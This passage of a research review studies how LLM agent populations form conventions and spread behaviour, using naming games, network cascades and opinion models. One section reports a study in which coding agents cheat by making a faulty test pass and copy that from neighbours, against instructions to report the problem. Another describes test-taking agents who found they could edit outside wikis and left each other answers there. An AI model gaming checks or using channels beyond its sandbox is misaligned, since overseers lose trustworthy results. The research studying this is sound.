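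P_k(i, j) comes from the table of word probabilities. Both agents say the first word with probability q(i)q(j), and the first agent then adds that meeting to its memory, dropping the oldest meeting if the memory already holds five. The other three outcomes have probabilities q(i)[1 − q(j)], [1 − q(i)]q(j) and [1 − q(i)][1 − q(j)], and each leads to a different new memory. P_k(i, j) is zero for any memory k that can't follow from i. The product x_i x_j relies on the mean-field assumption that two partners' memories are independent.

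A simplified game shows how the equation produces all three kinds of bias. Suppose agents remember only their latest meeting and always repeat a word that matched. After a mismatch, an agent that said the first word says it again with probability u, and an agent that said the second word switches to the first with probability v. Let s be the probability that a randomly chosen agent says the first word. Two agents both say it with probability s², and each of the two possible mismatches has probability s(1 − s). The chance of hearing the first word from an agent that has just had a meeting is therefore s² + (u + v)s(1 − s), and subtracting s gives

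ds/dt = (u + v − 1)s(1 − s)

An agent that treats the two words alike has u = 1 − v, so s stays constant. If u + v is 1.1, s rises to 1 from any starting value above zero. The agents' initial choices only set that starting value. A large group therefore ends on the first word whether its members initially chose it 60 percent of the time (amplified bias), 50 percent (induced bias) or 40 percent (reversed bias).

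The full calculation has to include all 1,365 memories, because a shorter history can give the wrong answer. After one mismatch, the Llama agents of Ashery and colleagues chose M with probability 0.005 if they had said M and 0.951 if they had said Q. These add up to 0.956, slightly less than the one M in the mismatched pair, so a population with one-meeting memories would drift slowly towards Q. The actual populations, with five-meeting memories, favoured M.

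### Fixed points and basins of attraction

At a fixed point of the rate equation, the double sum equals x_k for every memory k, so arrivals balance departures. Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents that remember only that word always repeat it. Flint et al. found that for most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the favoured word is the only stable outcome, or agreement on each of the two words is stable.

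When agreement on either word is stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the population moves to it. In the naming game, all memories start empty, so the favoured word is the one whose basin contains that state. In the preprint's calculations, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs in GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large population of GPT-4o agents that had agreed on the less favoured word would therefore keep using it, even though the population would never have reached that agreement from empty memories.

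Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups hold an established word, in this case a letter, by adding agents that always say the other one. These agents overturned the less favoured letter in Llama 3 70B groups when they made up only 2 percent of the group, but they had to make up 67 percent to overturn the favoured letter in Llama 2 70B groups. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any added agents, as we would expect if agreement on that letter was unstable.

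### Why the forecast fails for small groups

The rate equation gives the same outcome every time, but outcomes in small groups vary from run to run. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the equation predicts "African". Among simulated three-agent runs that reached agreement, only 59.9 percent settled on "African" (62.6 percent in the preprint), and the share approached 100 percent as groups grew.

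A rough calculation shows why population size matters so much. If first choices are even on average, the share choosing "African" varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. If we assume that the tipping point between the two basins is 40 percent, so that "White" wins only when this share starts below that, the calculation comes close to the simulated results.

| Agents | Runs ending on "African" | Crude calculation |
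|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 74% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 40 percent value is chosen to fit, and the real boundary depends on every agent's memory, not just on one share. But the mechanism is the one Flint et al. describe. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most agents' memories, and the group settles within a few rounds, before the bias has had much effect. In a large group, leads that arise by luck are too small to move the group into the other basin.

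The number of agents needed to make the outcome certain depends on both the model and the words. Two were enough for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", while Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. "Certain" here means that every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. Even if 1,000 runs all end on the same word, the chance of the other outcome could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

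Group size can also reverse the direction of the bias. Groups of Llama agents favoured "gay" over "straight" only when they had at least six members. In smaller groups, the first few choices mattered more, and these leaned towards "straight". Testing pairs of agents would therefore have given the wrong answer for groups of six or more.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found a similar shift in a game where one agent names an object and another listens. With eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat". Tanaka compares this to population genetics, where chance can decide which gene variant takes over a small population but a slight advantage decides it in a large one. In Tanaka's model, chance matters less when the population is larger, when each message contains more words, or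 when listeners change their beliefs less after each message. If there is no bias toward either word, chance decides the winner at every population size, and the number of rounds a group needs to agree grows in proportion to its size.

### Larger groups that agree and larger groups that don't

In the simulations by Flint et al., large populations of Llama agents stayed divided between "less" and "more" and between "old" and "young", although small ones could reach agreement. According to the rate equation, agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable, so a large population moves away from it and keeps using both words. A small group can still reach agreement by chance. Some small Qwen groups failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", but large ones always agreed.

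These divided populations were exceptions, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found a maximum size for complete agreement in most of the models they measured. The difference comes mainly from what the agents see. In the naming game, an agent sees at most five meetings regardless of population size, so its response function stays the same and adding agents only averages out chance variation. In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, the list of choices got longer as the group grew, and the older models' majority force fell. Adding agents therefore changed the response function and the mean-field forecast that depends on it.

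Another difference is that Flint et al. measured which word wins, while De Marzo and colleagues measured whether everyone agrees. A large group can be predictable without agreeing, for example if its members respond so weakly to the majority that the split always stays close to even.

Some of the apparent conflict between the two results also comes from their different definitions of agreement. De Marzo and colleagues required complete agreement, whereas Flint et al. counted a population as agreed once 98 percent of the last 3N meetings were matches, which allows about one choice in 100 to deviate, whatever the population's size. Under De Marzo and colleagues' formula, agents with a constant majority force of 2.35 would meet the 98 percent standard in a group of any size, but would probably reach complete agreement only in groups of up to about 110.

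### Meeting the same partners again

The rate equation assumes that any two agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by reusing the stored tables in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, where each agent met only its own contacts. Leaving out the two Llama pairs that stay divided, they had 42 combinations of model and word pair, all of which reached agreement in every run. In 40 of the 42, the same word won most runs in every type of network.

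The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had only four contacts, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. The reversal becomes stronger as the population grows, so it isn't a finite-size effect, and adding agents would not make these populations match the forecast.

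The cause must be repeated meetings. Every agent in the four-contact network has the same number of contacts, so the network differs from random pairing only in that the same neighbours keep meeting. Their memories become correlated, so the product x_i x_j no longer gives the right probability for a pair of memories. Such correlations can also help a population agree. In one of the two divided Llama pairs, sparse networks restored agreement, but only when agents kept the same neighbours.

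For most combinations, random pairing predicts the winning word well, but it often predicts the time to agreement poorly. When each agent had four contacts, Qwen populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as they did with random pairing. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long.

### Can testing a single agent reveal the bias?

Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. Quadir goes further, writing that when copies produce an outcome nobody chose, "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) also argue that single-agent behaviour alone cannot explain what emerges when agents interact.

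This is correct if single-agent testing means asking an agent for its preference with an empty memory. That first choice did not predict either the induced or the reversed biases, and repeating the test more often would not have helped.

But Quadir's statement is too strong, as the study it describes shows. Flint et al. obtained all 1,365 probabilities by testing one copy at a time, and those probabilities were enough to calculate the group's bias. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* had similar success with response curves measured one agent at a time. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that a model's weights stay fixed while agents interact, and that agents adapt only through the text in their prompts. Researchers can therefore measure a model's response to each possible history before any agents meet. They also need to know who meets whom, as the GPT-4o reversals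 show, but that is a fact about the system and doesn't require testing the agents in a group.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) states that there is still no theory linking the randomness of a model's answers to group consensus. But the rate equation already provides much of that link for the two-word game with random pairing.

The more serious limit on single-agent testing is the number of possible histories. Extending the memory from five meetings to ten would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. With ten words instead of two, there would be about 10 billion possible five-meeting memories. A researcher could save effort by querying only the memories that arise during a simulation, but this would help less with agents that converse freely, because they would rarely have the same history twice. Flint et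 al. also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and bias still grew with population size. The extra cost limited the size of those groups, and the larger number of histories made the mean-field calculation harder to apply.

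## Posts spreading through a network of agents

On a social network, an agent sees posts from the accounts it follows, rather than from the whole population or one random partner. Some agents follow three accounts, while others follow more than a hundred. Baumann and Starnini found that measurements of a single agent can still forecast how far a post spreads in such a network, but only if they record both how many accounts the agent follows and how many of those have shared the post.

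### The simulated network

Each population had 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Baumann and Starnini compared three kinds of network with different distributions of degree, which is the number of contacts an agent has. Two were Erdős–Rényi networks, which link pairs of agents at random, with an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. The third was a Barabási–Albert network, which is built by adding agents one at a time and linking each to three existing agents, more often to those that already have many links. Its average degree is close to six, but 71 percent of its agents have three to five contacts, while the most connected agent has 155.

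A run starts from a seed, a random fraction of agents that have already shared the post. Every other agent decides whether to share each time another of its contacts does. The prompt describes the agent as a user who tries to maximise engagement. It includes the text of the post and the number of peers who support the post (m of the k the agent follows), and the agent must answer YES or NO. The agent doesn't remember earlier refusals and can't take back a share. If several contacts share in the same round, the software prompts the agent with each new count in turn. The chain of shares, called a cascade, ends when a round has no new shares.

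The four posts called for limits on migration, an end to migration, defunding the police and a right to own a gun. The seed needed for a cascade to reach half of the agents ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 percent on the Barabási–Albert network, depending on the post, and from 5.9 to 20.6 percent on the denser Erdős–Rényi network.

### One model, many response curves

Baumann and Starnini measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They used 200 queries for each combination of m, k and post, or about two million queries per post to cover the 147 values of k they needed.

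The probability that an agent shares a post depends on both how many of its contacts share it and how many contacts it has. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shares with probability at most 0.01, but an agent with 20 out of 100 shares with probability 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the post. To be more likely than not to share, an agent with 20 contacts needs six or seven of them to share, while an agent with 152 contacts needs 12 to 18.

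The agents in this population are identical and behave differently only because their prompts contain different numbers, which depend on their positions in the network. An observer who didn't know this might well conclude that the network contained two types of agent, cautious and eager.

Baumann and Starnini consider this consistent with De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's finding that majority-following weakens in larger groups. The resemblance is loose, because in those experiments a larger group flattened the response curve but left its midpoint at an even split, whereas here the midpoint moves.

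The text of a post affects sharing most when an agent has few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared the post, the agent shares it with probability 0.82 if it is the gun post, 0.23 if it is the police post, 0.20 if it is the post about limiting migration, and 0.02 if it is the post about stopping migration. When an agent has 20 contacts, the fraction of them that must share before the agent does is about the same for all four posts.

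### From one decision to the whole cascade

An agent that declines gets another chance whenever a further contact shares. The forecast therefore needs the probability that the agent has shared at some point by the time m contacts have, which is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent with three contacts shares a post with probability 0.2 at the first exposure, 0.5 at the second and 0.9 at the third. It refuses the first two times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability that it has shared by the second exposure, F(2, 3), is 0.6. Likewise, F(3, 3) is 0.96. Baumann and Starnini show that sharing in this way is equivalent to giving each agent a fixed threshold, drawn at random before the run, which makes the network a version of Granovetter's crowd.

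The next step uses a theory that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let q be the probability that the agent at the far end of a randomly chosen link ends up sharing. It has to satisfy

q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k w_k A(k, q)

where ρ₀ is the seed fraction. In words, the agent at the end of the link either belongs to the seed or shares because enough of its own contacts do. The weight w_k is the probability that this agent has k contacts. It equals k times the fraction of agents with that degree, divided by the average degree, because an agent with 30 contacts is at the end of ten times as many links as an agent with three. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the agent's k − 1 other contacts shares independently with probability q. The calculation leaves out the contact at the near end of the link because q has to describe what happens without that contact's help.

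A forecaster solves this by iterating from q = 0. The final share of the population is then the seed plus the other agents that share, calculated with all k contacts and the ordinary distribution of degrees:

ρ_∞ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ_k p_k H(k, q)

Here p_k is the fraction of agents with k contacts, and H is the same average as A, but over k contacts instead of k − 1.

If every agent has three contacts and F takes the values from the example, A(k, q) is 0.4q + 0.2q². With a seed of 10 percent, q rises from 0.100 to 0.138, then to 0.153, and settles at 0.164. The cascade's final share is 20 percent, twice the seed.

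Duncan Watts derived a condition in 2002 for when even a tiny seed spreads through a large network. At the start, almost no agent has two sharing contacts, so each new sharer has to bring in more than one other agent through a single exposure:

Σ_k w_k (k − 1) F(1, k) > 1

In the example, the sum is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so a post with a tiny seed dies out. With the measured response to the gun post, the sum would be 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, and the post would spread. On the sparser Erdős–Rényi network, where many agents have only one contact or none, the sum was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. At 0.79, each seed agent starts a chain of roughly five sharers, counting itself. With enough seed agents, the chains overlap and agents see two contacts sharing the post instead of one. So the gun post spread from a seed of 1.6 percent to 73 percent of the network, while the reach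 of the other three posts grew smoothly with the size of the seed.

The forecasts closely matched the full simulations on all three networks, including the seed at which cascades tipped. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) had already used a mean-field model to describe how wrong answers spread among 100 networked LLMs, tracking agents with different numbers of contacts separately.

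### What goes wrong with an average agent

Measuring the response at every degree takes a lot of computation, so Baumann and Starnini also tried two shortcuts. One was to express the response curves as functions of m/k and average them over all the degrees in the network. The other was to measure the response at one high degree, 155 contacts, and apply it to every agent. They measured the absolute error in the final share of the population, averaged over seeds from 0.5 to 30 percent.

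Averaging did worst on the Barabási–Albert network, where the error was between 0.17 and 0.38 in simulations. The table gives the corresponding errors calculated from the theory, which are slightly lower. The large-group response has two columns because a forecaster can look it up by either the fraction or the number of contacts that share.

| Post | Seed needed to reach half | Error, averaged response | Error, large group by fraction | Error, large group by number |
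|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 6.1% | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.653 |
| Stop migration | 13.3% | 0.363 | 0.402 | 0.444 |
| Defund the police | 9.9% | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.551 |
| Right to own a gun | 4.4% | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.698 |

The averaged response is wrong because it gives every degree equal weight, however few agents have it. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11 percent of the Barabási–Albert network but 94 percent of the average. These agents share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the average greatly overstates how readily ordinary agents share and forecasts a cascade from almost any seed. The large-group response fails in the same way when looked up by fraction, because it treats one sharing contact out of three the same as 52 out of 155. When looked up by number, it forecasts almost no spread, because an agent with three contacts can never see the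 dozen or more shares that lead a hub to share.

Weighting each degree in the average by how often a link leads to it cuts the mean error over all twelve combinations of post and network from 0.140 to 0.076, but it increases the error in three of them. The error can also change direction. On the sparse network, averaging underpredicted the spread of the gun post by up to half of the population, because the averaged curve gives 0.45 for an agent with one sharing contact out of three, while the measured value is 0.82.

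The averaged response has no error when all agents have the same number of contacts, because there is only one curve to average. Baumann and Starnini started from a network in which everyone had seven contacts and moved links step by step, keeping the average at seven. As the number of contacts became more unequal, the error grew from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30. The large-group response was wrong even on the networks where everyone had seven contacts, with errors of 0.16 to 0.66, because it describes an agent that those networks don't contain.

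A single correction factor for each network can't remove the error, and the mathematics shows why. For small errors, the mistake in the final share is approximately

Σ W(m, k) δF(m, k)

where δF is the difference between the true and averaged values of F, and W is a weight that depends on the network and on how far the cascade has spread. The weight is largest for the combinations of m and k that agents actually encounter during the cascade. It also contains a factor of 1/(1 − G′), where G′ is the number of further links along which one extra sharer causes sharing. At G′ = 0.5 this factor is 2, and at G′ = 0.95, close to the tipping point, it is 20. Two posts can therefore have equally inaccurate averages overall but very different forecast errors, if the inaccuracy falls at different places. On the denser Erdős–Rényi network, three posts had nearly the same overall inaccuracy, 0.087 to 0.090,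 but errors of 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113.

Whether a forecaster can ignore an agent's degree, meaning its number of contacts, depends on what the agents see. Passaro and colleagues could reasonably model every agent as responding the same way, because the naming-game prompt never mentions the number of contacts. An agent's position in the network still affected the outcome. On the network with the most unequal degrees, agents committed to the losing word had to make up a median of 3 percent of the population to overturn a convention if they were the hubs, and 35 percent if they had the fewest contacts.

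In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how many of ten peers must endorse a claim before an agent accepts it. In their simulated networks of 30 agents, they scaled the number of believers among each agent's contacts to a count out of ten, so an agent with two believers among five contacts got the prompt for four out of ten. The simulations therefore assume that only the fraction of believers matters, and they can't be used to test that assumption.

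### How much the agreement proves

Once the measurement includes everything in the prompt, the forecast is almost bound to succeed. Each decision is an independent YES or NO whose probability, f(m, k), depends only on the post, m and k, so replacing the model with random draws from f changes nothing except sampling error. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge this and describe the failure of the shortcuts as the informative result. However, the police post spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than the measured response predicted. On the two Erdős–Rényi networks, its cascades were closer to the forecast from the averaged response than to the one from the full measurement, which is odd because agreement with the full measurement is nearly guaranteed.

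The evidence comes from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and nobody has checked whether the unusual response to the gun post persists when the post is reworded. The cascade theory also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely linked to each other, which is false of most real social networks. These links can change how far something spreads. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, claims reached an average of 67 percent of agents in clustered networks and 43 percent in nearly random ones with the same average number of contacts per agent, because an agent that needs several endorsements is more likely to get them from contacts who are linked to each other.

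The agents' lack of memory is probably the biggest simplification. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments, an agent that already held a belief followed a different curve from one deciding whether to adopt it. Whole populations kept believing a claim after the researchers removed all the committed believers who had spread it.

### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents that see each other's work and, in some experiments, carry their own history from one task to the next. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an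 agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent had six neighbours and could see their code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent.

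Those last two figures make the spread look more orderly than it was. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 live agents in its network, so most of the 11 percent must have started cheating without seeing another agent cheat. In a further experiment, Vaid found that 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none when there was no earlier work to see. A forecast based only on the number of cheating neighbours would miss cheating that starts this way.

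Whether an agent cheated depended as much on the problem as on its neighbours. Each agent worked on only one problem, and none of the 3,055 agents given the second one cheated. In a separate experiment with small teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one of their six teammates had. If we use this fraction as F(1, 6) and allow for the quarter of agents that never change, Watts's sum is about 5 × 0.75 × 0.76 = 2.9, which predicts that cheating spreads from a single agent. This prediction is roughly right for the first problem but entirely wrong for the second. A response measured on the gun post would likewise have been wrong for the migration posts.

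Agents' response to repeated exposure also follows a different pattern from their response to political posts. When the record of teammates' work marked cheats as accepted, 9 percent of GPT-4.1 agents cheated with no cheat in view, 86 percent with one and 94 percent with three. The first exposure accounts for nearly all of the increase, perhaps because it provides both working code and evidence that the system accepts cheats. Since one exposure is usually enough, clustering should do little to help cheating spread. Cheating reached slightly fewer agents in clustered networks than in random ones (26 percent against 34), but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

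A more direct test of memory gave agents a new problem after a first one, with no teammates' work to look at, so their current situation was identical. On the new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A function of m and k would have to give both groups the same probability. The formula for F(m, k) would also fail, because it multiplies the probabilities of refusal as if refusals were independent.

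Forecasters can still predict how such agents will behave, but they have to know what text is in the agents' context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the effect had disappeared. Other cues in the context had equally strong effects. In the networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds with warnings from the honest agents, compared with 30 percent without them. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

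### Agents on live platforms

The largest platform populated by agents is Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Attention was very uneven, as on human platforms, but discussions grew wider while barely growing deeper. If each comment prompted one more on average, depth and width would both grow roughly as the square root of n, the number of comments in a discussion. On Moltbook, depth grew as about n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. Most agents reply to the original post and seldom to each other's comments, so discussions rarely spread step by step as cascade theory describes. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) similarly found that 93.8 percent of comments were at the shallowest level.

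Moltbook is a poor place to measure a response function. The public data don't identify the model behind each agent, people can intervene in what their agents do, and the security firm Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 owners. Spam bots had flooded 0.8 percent of the posts, which held about half of all stored comments. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) nevertheless estimates how the adoption of phrases on Moltbook depends on exposure. It counts a phrase of two to five words as a cascade if two agents both used it, which would include many coincidences. Its two statistical models also give conflicting results. In one, adoption becomes more likely with the first exposures, and in the other, each additional exposure cuts the rate of adoption by 47 percent.

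Much better evidence comes from an accident in May and June 2026, when AI agents taking timed tests at OpenAI discovered that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside their closed test environments. The agents began leaving each other questions and answers there. Each agent was looking up numbers on public statistics sites and lasted about as long as one test. The complete edit record survives, so researchers can reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia analysed 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test tasks in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026).

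An agent choosing where to write could see a list of recent edits. The probability that it chose a given page was close to that page's share of the last 100 lines, with a fitted slope of 0.87. A page's visibility in the list mattered much more than its number of previous writers. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, one with ten lines in the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single line. Once a page had a few writers, having more made little difference if visibility was similar. In a simple model where agents start a new page 26 percent of the time and otherwise pick a recent line at random, 8.4 percent of pages had at least ten writers and 0.5 percent had at least 40. The actual figures were 9.7 and 0.7 percent.

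Agents copied wording in the same way. For 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test, De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of using form A was close to

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of A already on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of writing each form out of habit, whatever the page shows. This is a straight response curve with a slope below 1, so it has one stable fixed point, and all pages should eventually use the same mixture. They would take a very long time to get there. For terms invented on the wiki, the two habits add up to only 0.09 on average, which makes the slope 0.91, and old text stays on the page. If each writer responds to everything on the page, an early lead shrinks in proportion to n^−0.09 after n uses, so going from 10 uses to 100 removes only about a fifth of it. The first few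 writers therefore largely set the wording of a page, and the wiki became a patchwork of pages that were consistent internally but differed from one another. A forecast based on the average wording of the whole wiki would have missed that pattern.

These agents, too, drew on their own earlier wording. When that wording conflicted with the page they were reading, they followed the page 77 percent of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half the time for invented terms and for habits such as capitalisation.

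The wiki study fits its models to the same record it compares them with, so it doesn't test whether they can forecast the agents' behaviour. The record shows what agents could have read, but not what they actually read. Agents on the same page tended to have the same task, which could make them write alike without any copying. For example, "OECD" became a popular part of usernames on 20 June, and the OECD publishes the kind of statistics the agents were looking up. The invented terms are the most convincing evidence of copying, because an agent was unlikely to produce them without having seen them.

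## Agents with different roles that talk or trade over many rounds

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly saw a list, a count or a short record of past choices. Agents in real use often have different roles and send each other arguments in free text, so a forecaster can't measure the response to every possible prompt. El, Paeng and colleagues found in *Physics of Agents* (2026) that a short equation still predicts such an agent's next opinion fairly well. But they had to fit the equation to agents that were already talking in groups, and it predicts whole conversations much less accurately than single steps.

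### The communities

El and colleagues ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents. All the agents in a community used the same model, either GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each community spent eight rounds on one question with two possible answers, drawn from 40 competition mathematics problems and 20 political statements. For the political statements, each agent's prompt described a real person's background, politics and personality. For the mathematics problems, each agent got the worked solution to a different problem, so the agents differed in expertise.

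Agents exchanged messages over a fixed network in which each tie was friendly or unfriendly. The prompt grouped messages by whether they came from sources the agent tends to agree with (friendly ties) or disagree with (unfriendly ties). In every round, the software asked each agent five times for an immediate answer, took the majority answer as the agent's opinion, and had the agent write two sentences supporting it. Agents saw only the latest messages and had no other memory of earlier rounds.

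El and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents' repeated answers varied most, because a group that agrees from the start doesn't change. The filter matters because, in the new communities that Itkin (2026) ran for *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, nine of 23 combinations of model and question each had only one answer in the training data.

### Leanings, pulls and temperature

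In the fitted model, agent i chooses the answer coded +1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h/T)), where h = g + aF + bU

Here g is the agent's intrinsic leaning on the question. F is the sum of its friendly contacts' opinions, each counted as +1 or −1, and U is the same sum for its unfriendly contacts. The weights a and b set how strongly each kind of contact pulls. El and colleagues write the pulls with three coefficients, but only two are independent.

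Suppose g = 0.5, a = 1.5 and b = 0.2. An agent has three friendly contacts, two at +1 and one at −1, and one unfriendly contact at −1. Then h is 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.8, and at T = 1 the agent chooses +1 with probability 0.86. If one of the two friendly contacts at +1 switches to −1, the probability falls to 0.23.

T is the temperature of the equation, not the language model's sampling setting. The fitted rule has T = 1 by definition. Raising T to 4 would lower the 0.86 to 0.61, and at very high temperatures every choice is 50/50. El and colleagues varied T in simulations to find the critical temperature, at which a community's average opinion fluctuates most. It was above 1 for every model and both kinds of question, so the equation predicts that undecided communities will form firm opinions, and they did. If every agent had the same leaning and a friendly tie to every other, the equation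 would reduce to the Curie–Weiss model.

Each agent's leaning is calculated from numerical summaries of its persona and the question, with the same 16 weights for all agents. Agents with different roles can therefore share one response function, which takes the persona as an input.

The estimates of a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, while b never exceeded 0.73. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, b was positive, so agents moved towards even the contacts they supposedly tend to disagree with. Two opposing camps are hard to sustain with so little repulsion, and most communities drifted towards consensus.

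### How accurate the forecasts are

Because agents seldom change their answers, a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy. They grouped the observed steps by whether the agent switched and which answer it ended on, then averaged the accuracy over the four groups. The no-change rule scores exactly 50 percent on this measure.

The table gives balanced accuracy on questions and random networks not used for fitting. Each range covers the four models. "Whole run" means the forecast started from the initial opinions and received no further data.

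| Prediction rule | Political, next round | Political, whole run | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 59–65% | 50% | 53–62% |
| Leaning only | 46–60% | 46–60% | 45–59% | 45–59% |
| Leaning and population average | 54–68% | 57–66% | 65–73% | 56–68% |
| Friendly and unfriendly pulls equal and opposite | 52–76% | 48–67% | 50–68% | 48–60% |
| Separate pulls | 75–86% | 67–77% | 76–85% | 61–68% |

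Knowing an agent's actual contacts clearly helps to predict its next opinion, but over a whole run the advantage over using the population average often nearly disappears. On mathematics questions, the whole-run advantage was 10 points for GPT-4o-mini but less than half a point for Gemma and Llama. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average predicted whole runs on mathematics better than actual contacts did, at 70.9 percent against 67.4. The average also scores higher on ordinary accuracy in some cases, such as Gemma on mathematics. A mean-field forecast that allows for individual leanings therefore compares better with a contact-based forecast than the one-step results suggest.

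El and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on three families of networks that were not in the fitting data. The rule with separate pulls predicted the next opinion with 85 to 98 percent accuracy and whole runs with 60 to 89 percent accuracy. Two of these families, the square and triangular lattices, have only friendly ties, which removes the hardest part of the problem. On those two, the rule with equal and opposite pulls did nearly as well.

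Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of the published runs and measured the error in forecasts of a community's average opinion, which runs from −1 to 1. Including neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of single steps in all 16 settings. On new questions, it reduced the error in the group forecast by only 0.03 on average, and when the networks were also new, the reduction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some errors remained very large, such as about 0.49 for Qwen on mathematics, which is equivalent to putting a quarter of the agents on the wrong side. For Llama on political questions and new networks, the rule that included neighbours' opinions predicted single steps best but had a group error of 0.53, against 0.17 for a rule that ignored interaction. Itkin's rules leave out personas and question content, so they are not an exact test of the original model. When Itkin added those features,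 the reduction in error on new networks rose from about 0.02 to 0.03 and became distinguishable from zero.

Prediction is difficult partly because repeated runs of the same community often end differently, as El and colleagues found when they ran every combination of question and network four times. They therefore also compared how often each of five outcomes, such as a lasting split or a change of majority, occurred in the simulated and actual communities. The shares differed by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. That accuracy is useful to someone who runs many communities, but much less useful for forecasting a single one.

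### Correct agents and political drift

On mathematics questions, majorities that started out wrong became right more often than majorities that started out right became wrong. To explain this, El and colleagues fitted one pull for contacts that currently held the correct answer and another for contacts that did not. In all four models, friendly contacts with the correct answer pulled 11 to 17 percent harder than friendly contacts with a wrong answer, once the pull common to all contacts is included. Among unfriendly contacts, those with wrong answers pushed harder.

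A fixed leaning towards the truth in the agent itself could also explain this finding, because in the equation it has the same effect as a stronger pull from correct contacts. For an agent with four friendly contacts, c of them correct, the total pull towards the correct answer is pc − q(4 − c), where p is the weight of each correct contact and q the weight of each wrong one. Raising p and lowering q by the same amount d adds 4d, whatever c is. The fitted leanings contain no information about which answer is correct, and only differences in the number of contacts could separate the two explanations. The finding may still be right, since a correct answer is easier to defend in two sentences, but it isn't a direct measurement of influence.

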